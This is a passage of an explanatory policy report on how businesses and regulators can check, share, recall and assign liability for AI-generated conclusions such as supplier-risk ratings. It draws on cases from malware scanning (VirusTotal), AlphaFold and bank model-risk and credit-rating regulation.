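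4. If at least two-thirds of the votes confirm the answer, it stands. Otherwise, the operator loses its deposit, part of which goes to the challenger and the verifiers, and the committee's majority answer replaces the original.

Let *G* be the operator's gain from cheating, *S* the deposit it would lose and *π* the chance of a successful challenge. Cheating loses money on average when (1 − *π*)*G* is less than *πS*, so *π* must exceed *G*/(*G* + *S*). If a cheaper model saves the operator $1 on a rating and the deposit is $10,000, a *π* of about one in 10,000 is enough. But if a supplier offers $50,000 for one false "low risk" rating, *π* must exceed 83%. The deposit therefore has to be large enough to deter the operator from taking the largest bribe.

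The formula takes the challenge rate as given, but the verifier's dilemma applies here too. When operators are honest, challengers win nothing and may stop checking. Alves and colleagues propose random audits, funded by usage fees, to keep the rate above zero. The voting rule also makes it easier to punish an honest operator than to protect a false answer, since slightly more than a third of the votes can take an honest operator's deposit, while a false answer needs two-thirds to survive a challenge.

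A re-run can't settle a dispute about the facts in a rating, so the firms also need a cheap way to find the exact point in dispute. Allen and colleagues describe how some blockchain systems do this for long calculations. The two parties compare their results at the midpoint. If the results match, the disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until one step remains, and the arbiter checks only that step. The method has not yet worked well for AI models, partly because of the overhead of recording every change in memory, but it would suit a supplier's accounts. If two parties publish running totals for a list of 64 debts, six comparisons find the first entry on which they differ.

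Somebody still has to judge that entry, and judges can have an interest in the result. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, sends challenged results to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. In March 2025 it settled a $7 million market as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Donald Trump, although nobody had confirmed one. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* cites a report that one holder used three accounts to cast about 25% of the votes. A quarter of the votes can decide a close vote but can't win alone, so others must have voted the same way. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution*, the outcome stood and Polymarket refused refunds. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports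 a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation. The 200 firms could reduce this risk by giving each firm one vote and excluding any firm that does business with the supplier.

Sharing one auditor avoids votes but concentrates the risk in that auditor. The three shared re-derivations would cost each firm $225 a month if an auditor did them at cost. The consumers should choose and pay the auditor themselves, because if the service pays, an auditor that finds too many errors may lose the contract. They can also test the auditor by adding 100 ratings they know are wrong to its queue, without sending those ratings to any buyer. If its checks catch half of errors, it should flag about 50 of these ratings, whereas skipping half the work would reduce that to about 25, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

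A public register leaves the checking to its members but records what each has done. Each entry lists a conclusion and any checks of it, with their evidence and results. If an entry lists no checks, a firm knows it can't rely on somebody else having looked. Members can also use the register to divide up the work. If each firm's analysts rate 20 suppliers a month to stay in practice, and the register assigns each firm different ones, the 200 firms together cover 4,000 of the 10,000 suppliers each month. But a register is only useful if the checks it records were actually done.

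### When malware scanners repeated one another

VirusTotal works much like a public register. Users upload a file, and scanners from more than 70 security companies label it as harmless or malicious. In 2009 a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked the antivirus company Kaspersky to mark it as malicious, and uploaded it. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it.

*On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how the company repeated the experiment in 2010. Kaspersky created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 several times. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies' scanners flagged the ten marked files. Kaspersky acknowledged that some of these detections probably came from overly aggressive rules rather than copying. The post doesn't give a count of detections for the ten unmarked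 files, which would have helped separate the two causes.

ESET, a rival, disputed how bad the results were. Its research team's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (WeLiveSecurity, 2010) points out that several vendors flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one product merely called them "suspicious". But ESET agreed that a false detection could spread through the industry very quickly if companies added it without examining the file.

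Companies had a reason to copy other scanners' verdicts. Magazines tested scanners on hundreds of thousands of files, too many for anyone to examine, so testers often classified a file by how other scanners had classified it. A scanner that correctly passed a clean file could therefore lose marks because its rivals had wrongly flagged that file. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement on Securelist, researchers from Kaspersky and ESET defended using several scanners as a starting point for analysis, but not as a substitute for examining the file.

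ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* describes how an unknown actor exploited the habit in 2012 and 2013 by slightly altering legitimate files and reporting them to VirusTotal as malicious. Several antivirus programs, including Kaspersky's, then flagged legitimate files. In 2015 Lincoln Daily News carried a Reuters report alleging that Kaspersky had run a secret campaign to mislead rivals. SecurityWeek reported the company's denial.

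A much larger study measured how often scanners follow one another. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues scanned 14,423 files every day for more than a year and compared the labels from 65 scanners. They defined one scanner's influence on another as the share of the first scanner's label changes that the second repeated on the same file within seven days. A few scanners tended to follow almost all the others, but no single scanner led the rest. Other researchers had used lists of trusted scanners that included one of the followers, F-Secure.

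Six scanners, most of them from different companies, had almost identical label histories for about 98% of the files. Their six verdicts together probably provide little more evidence than one. Zhu and colleagues note that two scanners may follow the same outside blacklist, with one reacting more slowly, so the similarity doesn't prove that the scanners copied one another.

Scanners can also agree because they share a bad rule. Zhu and colleagues took harmless programs and scrambled their code, as legitimate companies sometimes do to protect it. About three-quarters of the scanners flagged at least some of these programs, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The scanners seem to have treated scrambling itself as a sign of malware.

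More detailed verdicts help to show whether checkers who agree reached their conclusions independently. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) compared scanners of web addresses. Two scanners that flag the same addresses but name different kinds of attack may be using different evidence. The study suggests giving less weight to the combined vote of two scanners if they also name the same kinds of attack. The same comparison could be made in a register of supplier ratings if checkers submitted their debt figures as well as their verdicts.

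### The AlphaFold Database

Biologists share AI conclusions on a far larger scale. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of AlphaFold's predictions in July 2021 with about 365,000 entries, and a year later they expanded it to more than 200 million.

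If each prediction takes ten minutes on a GPU, filling the database with 200 million predictions took about 3,800 years of GPU time. The database doesn't save that same amount, since many entries may never be looked up. The saving comes from proteins that many people study. If 1,000 laboratories download one prediction instead of each running the model, they avoid 999 repeat runs, or about a week of GPU time. They also avoid installing the model and learning to use it.

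A laboratory that downloads an AlphaFold prediction inherits the model's conclusion, along with scores that show where to be careful. Each amino acid has a confidence score from 0 to 100. A score above 90 means very high confidence in the local structure, and a score below 50 often marks a stretch with no fixed shape. A separate measure estimates the error in the position of one part of the protein relative to another. A biologist can therefore rely on one region and ignore the next. A supplier rating could similarly give one score for the debt figure and another for the search of court records. However, AlphaFold's scores come from the same model as its predictions, so a wrong prediction can still have a high score. Laboratory experiments provide the independent check, and biologists share those results in a public archive too.

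The database also records its revisions. In November 2022 it replaced about 4% of its predictions, or roughly eight million, because a numerical bug had made them less accurate. The bug had also lowered their confidence scores, so users who ignored low-scoring regions had some protection. Correcting the database does not update the copies on a laboratory's own computers, so someone has to look for the old ones, which can be identified by the version number in each file name.

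### Recalling a withdrawn conclusion

Suppose the supplier-risk service discovers that it has misread the units in one format of accounts, and that this affects 12 ratings. Replacing them in its own database isn't enough, because 200 firms have already used them. A recall could work as follows:

1. The service searches its records for every rating that used the same model version and the same format of accounts.
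2. It publishes a signed notice that lists the affected ratings by number and version, explains the fault and gives corrected figures where it has them.
3. Each firm finds the decisions that used those ratings and puts any unfinished orders on hold.
4. The firm works out which decisions the correction changes. If a supplier's debts rise from 55% of assets to 60%, it is still low-risk under the 70% limit and the order can go ahead.
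5. The firm sends the notice to anyone who received the rating, or a conclusion based on it, and reports back to the service.

This is possible only if the firms and the service have kept the right records. The service needs to give each version of each rating a permanent number, and to record the model version, the source documents and any earlier conclusions used to produce it. Each firm needs to record which version it used for each decision, whether it checked the rating, and who it passed the rating to. EigenAI's receipts contain part of this information. They identify the model and the type of GPU, and include fingerprints of the request and the answer. But a fingerprint can only confirm that a document is the right one, so a firm also needs an index to find every decision that used the document.

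Notices can get lost. If each company forwards 90% of the notices it receives, a company three steps from the service receives only 73% of them. Looking up a rating's status in the register just before using it is safer, because the lookup doesn't depend on anyone in between. Ratings should also expire. With a 30-day limit, a company that misses a notice can keep using a withdrawn rating for at most 30 days.

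A recall can't undo a payment or a delivery. If a decision is hard to reverse, a firm should wait until the challenge period ends before acting on the rating, unless the harm from the delay outweighs the risk it removes.

A system may also keep the rules it learnt from a conclusion after that conclusion is removed. After Kaspersky's experiment, at least two products reportedly flagged a new, harmless program built with the same compiler and settings as the test files. WeLiveSecurity asked whether the false detections had led companies to write a rule against that compiler's output. If so, withdrawing the ten original verdicts would not have removed the rule. A firm that has trained its own model on ratings that were later withdrawn faces the same problem, and it can find the affected model only if it recorded which ratings it trained on.

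## What regulators require of consumers and providers

A recall works only if firms have recorded which conclusions they used. In most industries they keep such records by choice, but since 2011 US regulators have advised banks to keep a similar record, an inventory of their models that notes where each one's inputs come from, including any other models that feed it. Finance also has the most developed rules on when a firm may rely on another company's model, what the firm should check itself, what the provider should disclose, and who is responsible for a wrong result.

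### The 2011 guidance for US banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risk of relying on models, such as those that predict loan losses. The main principle of the Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, was "effective challenge", defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

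The FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, adopted guidance in 2017 on how banks should check their models (FDIC, 2024). The people who validate a model should generally not have built it or use it, and they should have no stake in the result. They should examine its design, monitor it in use and compare its outputs with what later happens. The bank should review each model at least once a year. The regulators did not want to leave these checks to a model's users, who rarely question a result that benefits them.

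The same principles applied to models that a bank bought from a vendor. The vendor was expected to supply test results, evidence about the design, and a clear account of the model's limitations. The bank had to validate its own use of the model, track its performance against the bank's own outcomes, and plan for losing the vendor. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank was expected to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the outputs changed, and on comparing the model with others.

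The regulators cautioned that a difference between a model and its benchmark does not prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. A close match is evidence for the model, but it can give "a false degree of comfort". The regulators offered no way to measure how much of that comfort is false. A bank can do this by counting how many of the model's known errors the benchmark repeats.

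A bank could also hire outsiders to validate a model, as long as someone at the bank could understand and evaluate their work. Many banks could therefore use the same validator for one vendor's model. Each bank would still have to check that the model suited its own use, since a supplier rating that works for manufacturers may not work for software companies.

A single bank may see too few outcomes to notice that a model's error rate has risen, which is also a problem with a monthly test on 200 new cases. Banks would notice sooner if they pooled their outcomes.

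### What replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

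| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, importance and rate of change |
| Vendor models | Bank obtains design evidence, test results and limitations | Bank develops an understanding of design, data and performance |
| Loss of a vendor | Bank has a contingency plan | Not covered in the section on vendors |
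| Weaknesses that models share | Bank considers shared assumptions, data and methods when it assesses its models together | Same |
| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The last row matters most for AI conclusions. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The supplier-risk service's ratings would therefore fall under the guidance if they came from a traditional statistical model but not if the same ratings came from a language model, even though a wrong rating would cost just as much in either case.

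*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion piece in *American Banker*, objected that bankers would have to sort out the risks of AI agents by themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. Examiners did not wait for the responses and by June were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026).

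State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, acted separately. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

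The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The name comes from an executive order and covers what regulators used to call artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems. OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider what could happen if a system fails, and how much authority the bank has given it, before considering how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a supplier rating that automatically cancels an order deserves more checking than one a buyer reads first.

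The OCC's supervisory framework creates no enforceable standards. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank can adapt its validation when it relies on another company's model or one that keeps changing. This flexibility is realistic, because an annual review is of little use for a model that its vendor updates every month, but it leaves each bank to decide how much checking is enough.

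The OCC also declined to require banks to add up their AI risks. The April guidance asks them to look for data and methods that could make several models fail together, but it excludes the systems for which that risk is most pressing. A bank's chatbot, fraud alerts and supplier ratings may all depend on one company's language model.

### Measuring dependence across the financial system

A single bank cannot see how many others use the same model. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, set out indicators for tracking this shared dependence through *criticality* (how much harm a failure would do), *concentration* (how far firms depend on the same few providers) and *substitutability* (how easily they could switch). The FSB also found that authorities lacked much of the data they would need.

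How concentrated a market appears depends on whether a regulator counts brands or the models behind them. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares, and its reciprocal is the number of equal-sized providers that would give the same concentration. Suppose four services each sell a quarter of all supplier ratings. Counted by brand, the sum is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, which is equivalent to four providers. If three of the services run the same model, the shares by model are 75% and 25%, so the sum is 0.625, which is equivalent to 1.6 providers.

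In June 2026 the FSB consulted on a "menu" of 12 sound practices for governing AI, aimed at firms' boards and senior managers (FSB, 2026). A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) divides them into company-wide governance, the development and use of AI systems, and a third group that includes risks from outside providers. The final version came out in October, as reported in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

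The practices do not bind anyone unless national authorities adopt them. GFMA (2026), an industry body, asked the FSB to ensure that neither the practices nor their case studies become prescriptive rules. A fair argument for this is that a fixed list of checks soon goes out of date. But each firm weighs its own losses, while the FSB's indicators are meant to detect harm that falls on everybody at once.

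### Direct supervision of critical providers

The UK and the EU have gone further and put some providers under the supervision of financial regulators. According to HM Treasury (2024), a Bank of England committee concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly. Parliament passed the law needed for this oversight in 2023.

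The Treasury named the first four *critical third parties* in 2026. They are the companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services in the UK. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) gives 13 July as the start of oversight. The four companies must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, published by Compare the Cloud in 2026, lists regulators' powers to require scenario tests, self-assessments and incident reports to both regulators and affected firms.

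The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reports that the EU designated 19 companies in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and IBM. British and European regulators have since agreed to cooperate in overseeing such companies.

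Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in either group, although several of the designated cloud companies sell access to AI models. A committee of British MPs has called for the Treasury to designate major AI providers too (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026). From 2027, British financial firms will also have to give regulators more detail about the companies they depend on, which should make it easier to find hidden dependence on the same few companies.

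A bank keeps its own duties when regulators designate one of its technology providers as critical. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) says that firms must still understand their dependencies, test their response to disruption and keep their exit plans up to date. Under DORA, a financial firm likewise remains fully responsible for what it outsources. It must also keep a register of its technology contracts and, before signing one for an important function, consider whether it would depend too heavily on one provider.

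Both regimes mainly aim to keep services running and secure. A cloud company can pass every resilience test while hosting a model that misreads a supplier's debts. Supervisors can therefore use these powers to limit the effect of outages, but can do much less with them about wrong answers from a service that is running normally.

### The EU AI Act's chain of duties

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to the quality of the answers. It gives different duties to the company that develops a general-purpose model, the company that builds a system on it and the organisation that uses the system:

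| Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Give companies that build on the model documentation of its capabilities and limitations; publish a summary of the training content | Since 2 August 2025; models already on sale then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Developer of one of the most powerful models | Also evaluate it, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | As above |
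| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test accuracy, enable logging and supply instructions | 2 August 2026 in the Act as passed |
| User ("deployer") of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent human overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months | 2 August 2026 in the Act as passed |

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which for credit scoring would apply by December 2027 at the latest. A firm should check the current date for its own system before planning around the original one.

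A customer that changes an AI system's purpose can take on the provider's responsibilities. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, but assessing a company's is not. If the supplier-risk service sells its system to a bank, and the bank adapts it to decide on personal loans, the bank becomes the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original service must cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly said that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

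The model's developer must give its documentation to the rating service, but not to the 200 customers that buy only the service's conclusions. A customer may not even count as a deployer, because it never uses the AI system itself. It would have to get information about the model through its contract with the service.

EU data-protection law can reach the originator more directly. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe the applicant nothing, even though it could explain the score and the lender could not. The ruling protects individuals, so a company rejected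 as a supplier could not use it.

A buyer would also struggle to recover its $400. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals for injury and for damage to property or data, not businesses for bad purchases. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. The contract between the firm and the service will usually determine who pays, and a service with 200 customers has little reason to accept unlimited liability to any of them.

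### What happened with credit ratings

Lawmakers have already tried to stop firms from relying on a few shared conclusions. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, many rules used ratings to determine which bonds an investor could hold or how much capital a bank needed, and three agencies issued most ratings. The US commission that investigated the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

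In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards. National banks must now judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments, though they can still consult ratings. A 2013 EU regulation similarly requires financial firms to make their own assessments and not rely "solely or mechanistically" on an agency's ratings.

Regulators had difficulty finding a substitute for ratings. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, proposed replacing them with a few simple measures, such as a company's revenue and debt. After objections, it brought ratings back a year later but also required banks to do their own analysis. US regulators could not bring ratings back. Their standard approach gives almost all companies the same weight, so a loan to a very safe company requires as much capital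 as a loan to a weak one. Removing ratings eliminated useful information as well as errors.

Private reliance on ratings also proved hard to reduce. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner found that references to ratings in the investment rules of US bond funds did not become rarer in the decade after 2010. The funds had their own reasons to use ratings, since an investor can easily check whether a manager has kept to a limit based on published ratings, but not whether the manager's private analysis was sound. The three large agencies still issue well over 90% of outstanding US ratings.

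In 2009, American insurance regulators stopped using agency ratings to set capital for mortgage securities and hired two investment firms, PIMCO and BlackRock, to estimate losses instead. The whole industry still relied on a shared assessment. Becker, Opp and Saidi found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. The reform also eliminated the capital that insurers held against unexpected losses on these securities, so the study can't isolate the effect of removing ratings. But it does show that changing who makes the assessment can matter less than changing what firms must do with it.

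Reliable figures for what the reforms cost small firms are scarce, but the cost is clearly larger relative to their size. An analyst paid $100,000 a year costs 0.01% of a $1 billion bond portfolio annually, but 1% of a $10 million one. In its 2010 principles on ratings, the FSB accepted that smaller institutions might lack the resources to assess every investment, but said they should still not rely on ratings mechanically and should disclose how they assessed credit. Requiring every user of an AI conclusion to carry out the same independent check would create a similar burden, and might lead small firms to buy the check from the same few companies.

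### Weighing the policy options

Suppose a regulator requires all 200 firms to check every supplier rating independently. The firms gain about $3.4 million a month, after paying for the checks, if they use the $1.50 check that catches half of errors, but lose about $1.1 million a month if they use the $1.50 check that catches 20%. A rule that only requires a check would allow either. If all the firms buy the same check from the same company, they also pay 200 times for one set of results.

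Requiring a weak check can increase the number of errors that firms act on. If suspicious buyers catch 30% of the service's 200 monthly errors themselves, each firm acts on 140. If buyers stop looking because every rating has passed a required check, and that check catches only 20%, each firm acts on 160. A regulator that requires checks should therefore also require that they be tested on known errors to show how many they catch. It could accept one good shared check in place of 200 separate ones.

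**Provider liability.** A check that catches half of errors is worth $4 per rating to one firm, but $800 to a service that must compensate all 200 firms using the rating. Liability therefore gives the service the strongest incentive to check, and the service can check once for everyone.

In the credit-rating precedent, the requirements on issuers and rating agencies conflicted. In July 2010 Congress made agencies liable as experts if issuers quoted their ratings in certain offering documents. The agencies refused permission to quote them. Securities rules still required ratings in the documents for some asset-backed bonds, so issuers could not sell those bonds publicly until the regulator waived the requirement.

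The second problem is excessive caution. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the 2010 reforms, which increased rating agencies' legal liability. After the reforms, the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. Liability may not have been the cause, since the agencies also had reputations to repair after the crisis. But a supplier-risk service that has to pay damages only for wrong "low risk" ratings would have a reason to call doubtful suppliers high-risk.

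The service might also be unable to pay damages. A fault affecting 500 ratings would cost the firms $40 million, while deriving a whole month's ratings costs the service $15,000. A better rule would hold the service liable for skipping agreed checks or hiding known faults, and require insurance for that liability. The EU's rule for rating agencies similarly covers only deliberate or grossly negligent breaches.

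**Limits on concentration.** A regulator could forbid any service to supply more than half of the 200 firms. The benefit depends on the quality of the second service. The figures below use the earlier example in which simultaneous errors drive up the price of emergency stock, and assume that the two services' errors are independent:

| Services, each used by an equal share of firms | Expected firms in error per supplier | Standard deviation | Expected total loss per supplier |
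|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong 2% of the time | 4 | 28 | $9,600 |
| Two, both wrong 2% of the time | 4 | 20 | $5,680 |
| Two, wrong 2% and 5% of the time | 7 | 26 | $10,000 |

The limit reduces losses only if the second service is wrong less than about 4.7% of the time. If the two services make the same errors, the benefit shrinks further, and if they run the same model, it may disappear. The EU took a milder approach with rating agencies. An issuer that hires two or more agencies must consider a small one but does not have to choose it.

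Telling customers which model and version produced a conclusion, and when the model changed, costs little compared with the other options. Disclosure doesn't correct errors by itself, and two models with different names can still fail on the same cases. Some providers will object that it exposes commercial secrets, although they could give the most sensitive details only to the regulator.

Regulators should first require disclosure of which models produced the conclusions, because the other measures work badly without it. They could not otherwise tell whether a required check is independent, whether a limit on market share has reduced dependence, or which provider caused a loss. For conclusions that many firms use, regulators should next require the service to run a strong check and show customers the measured share of errors it catches. Each firm would then have to check only what the service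 cannot know, such as whether the service's definition of "low risk" fits that firm's needs.
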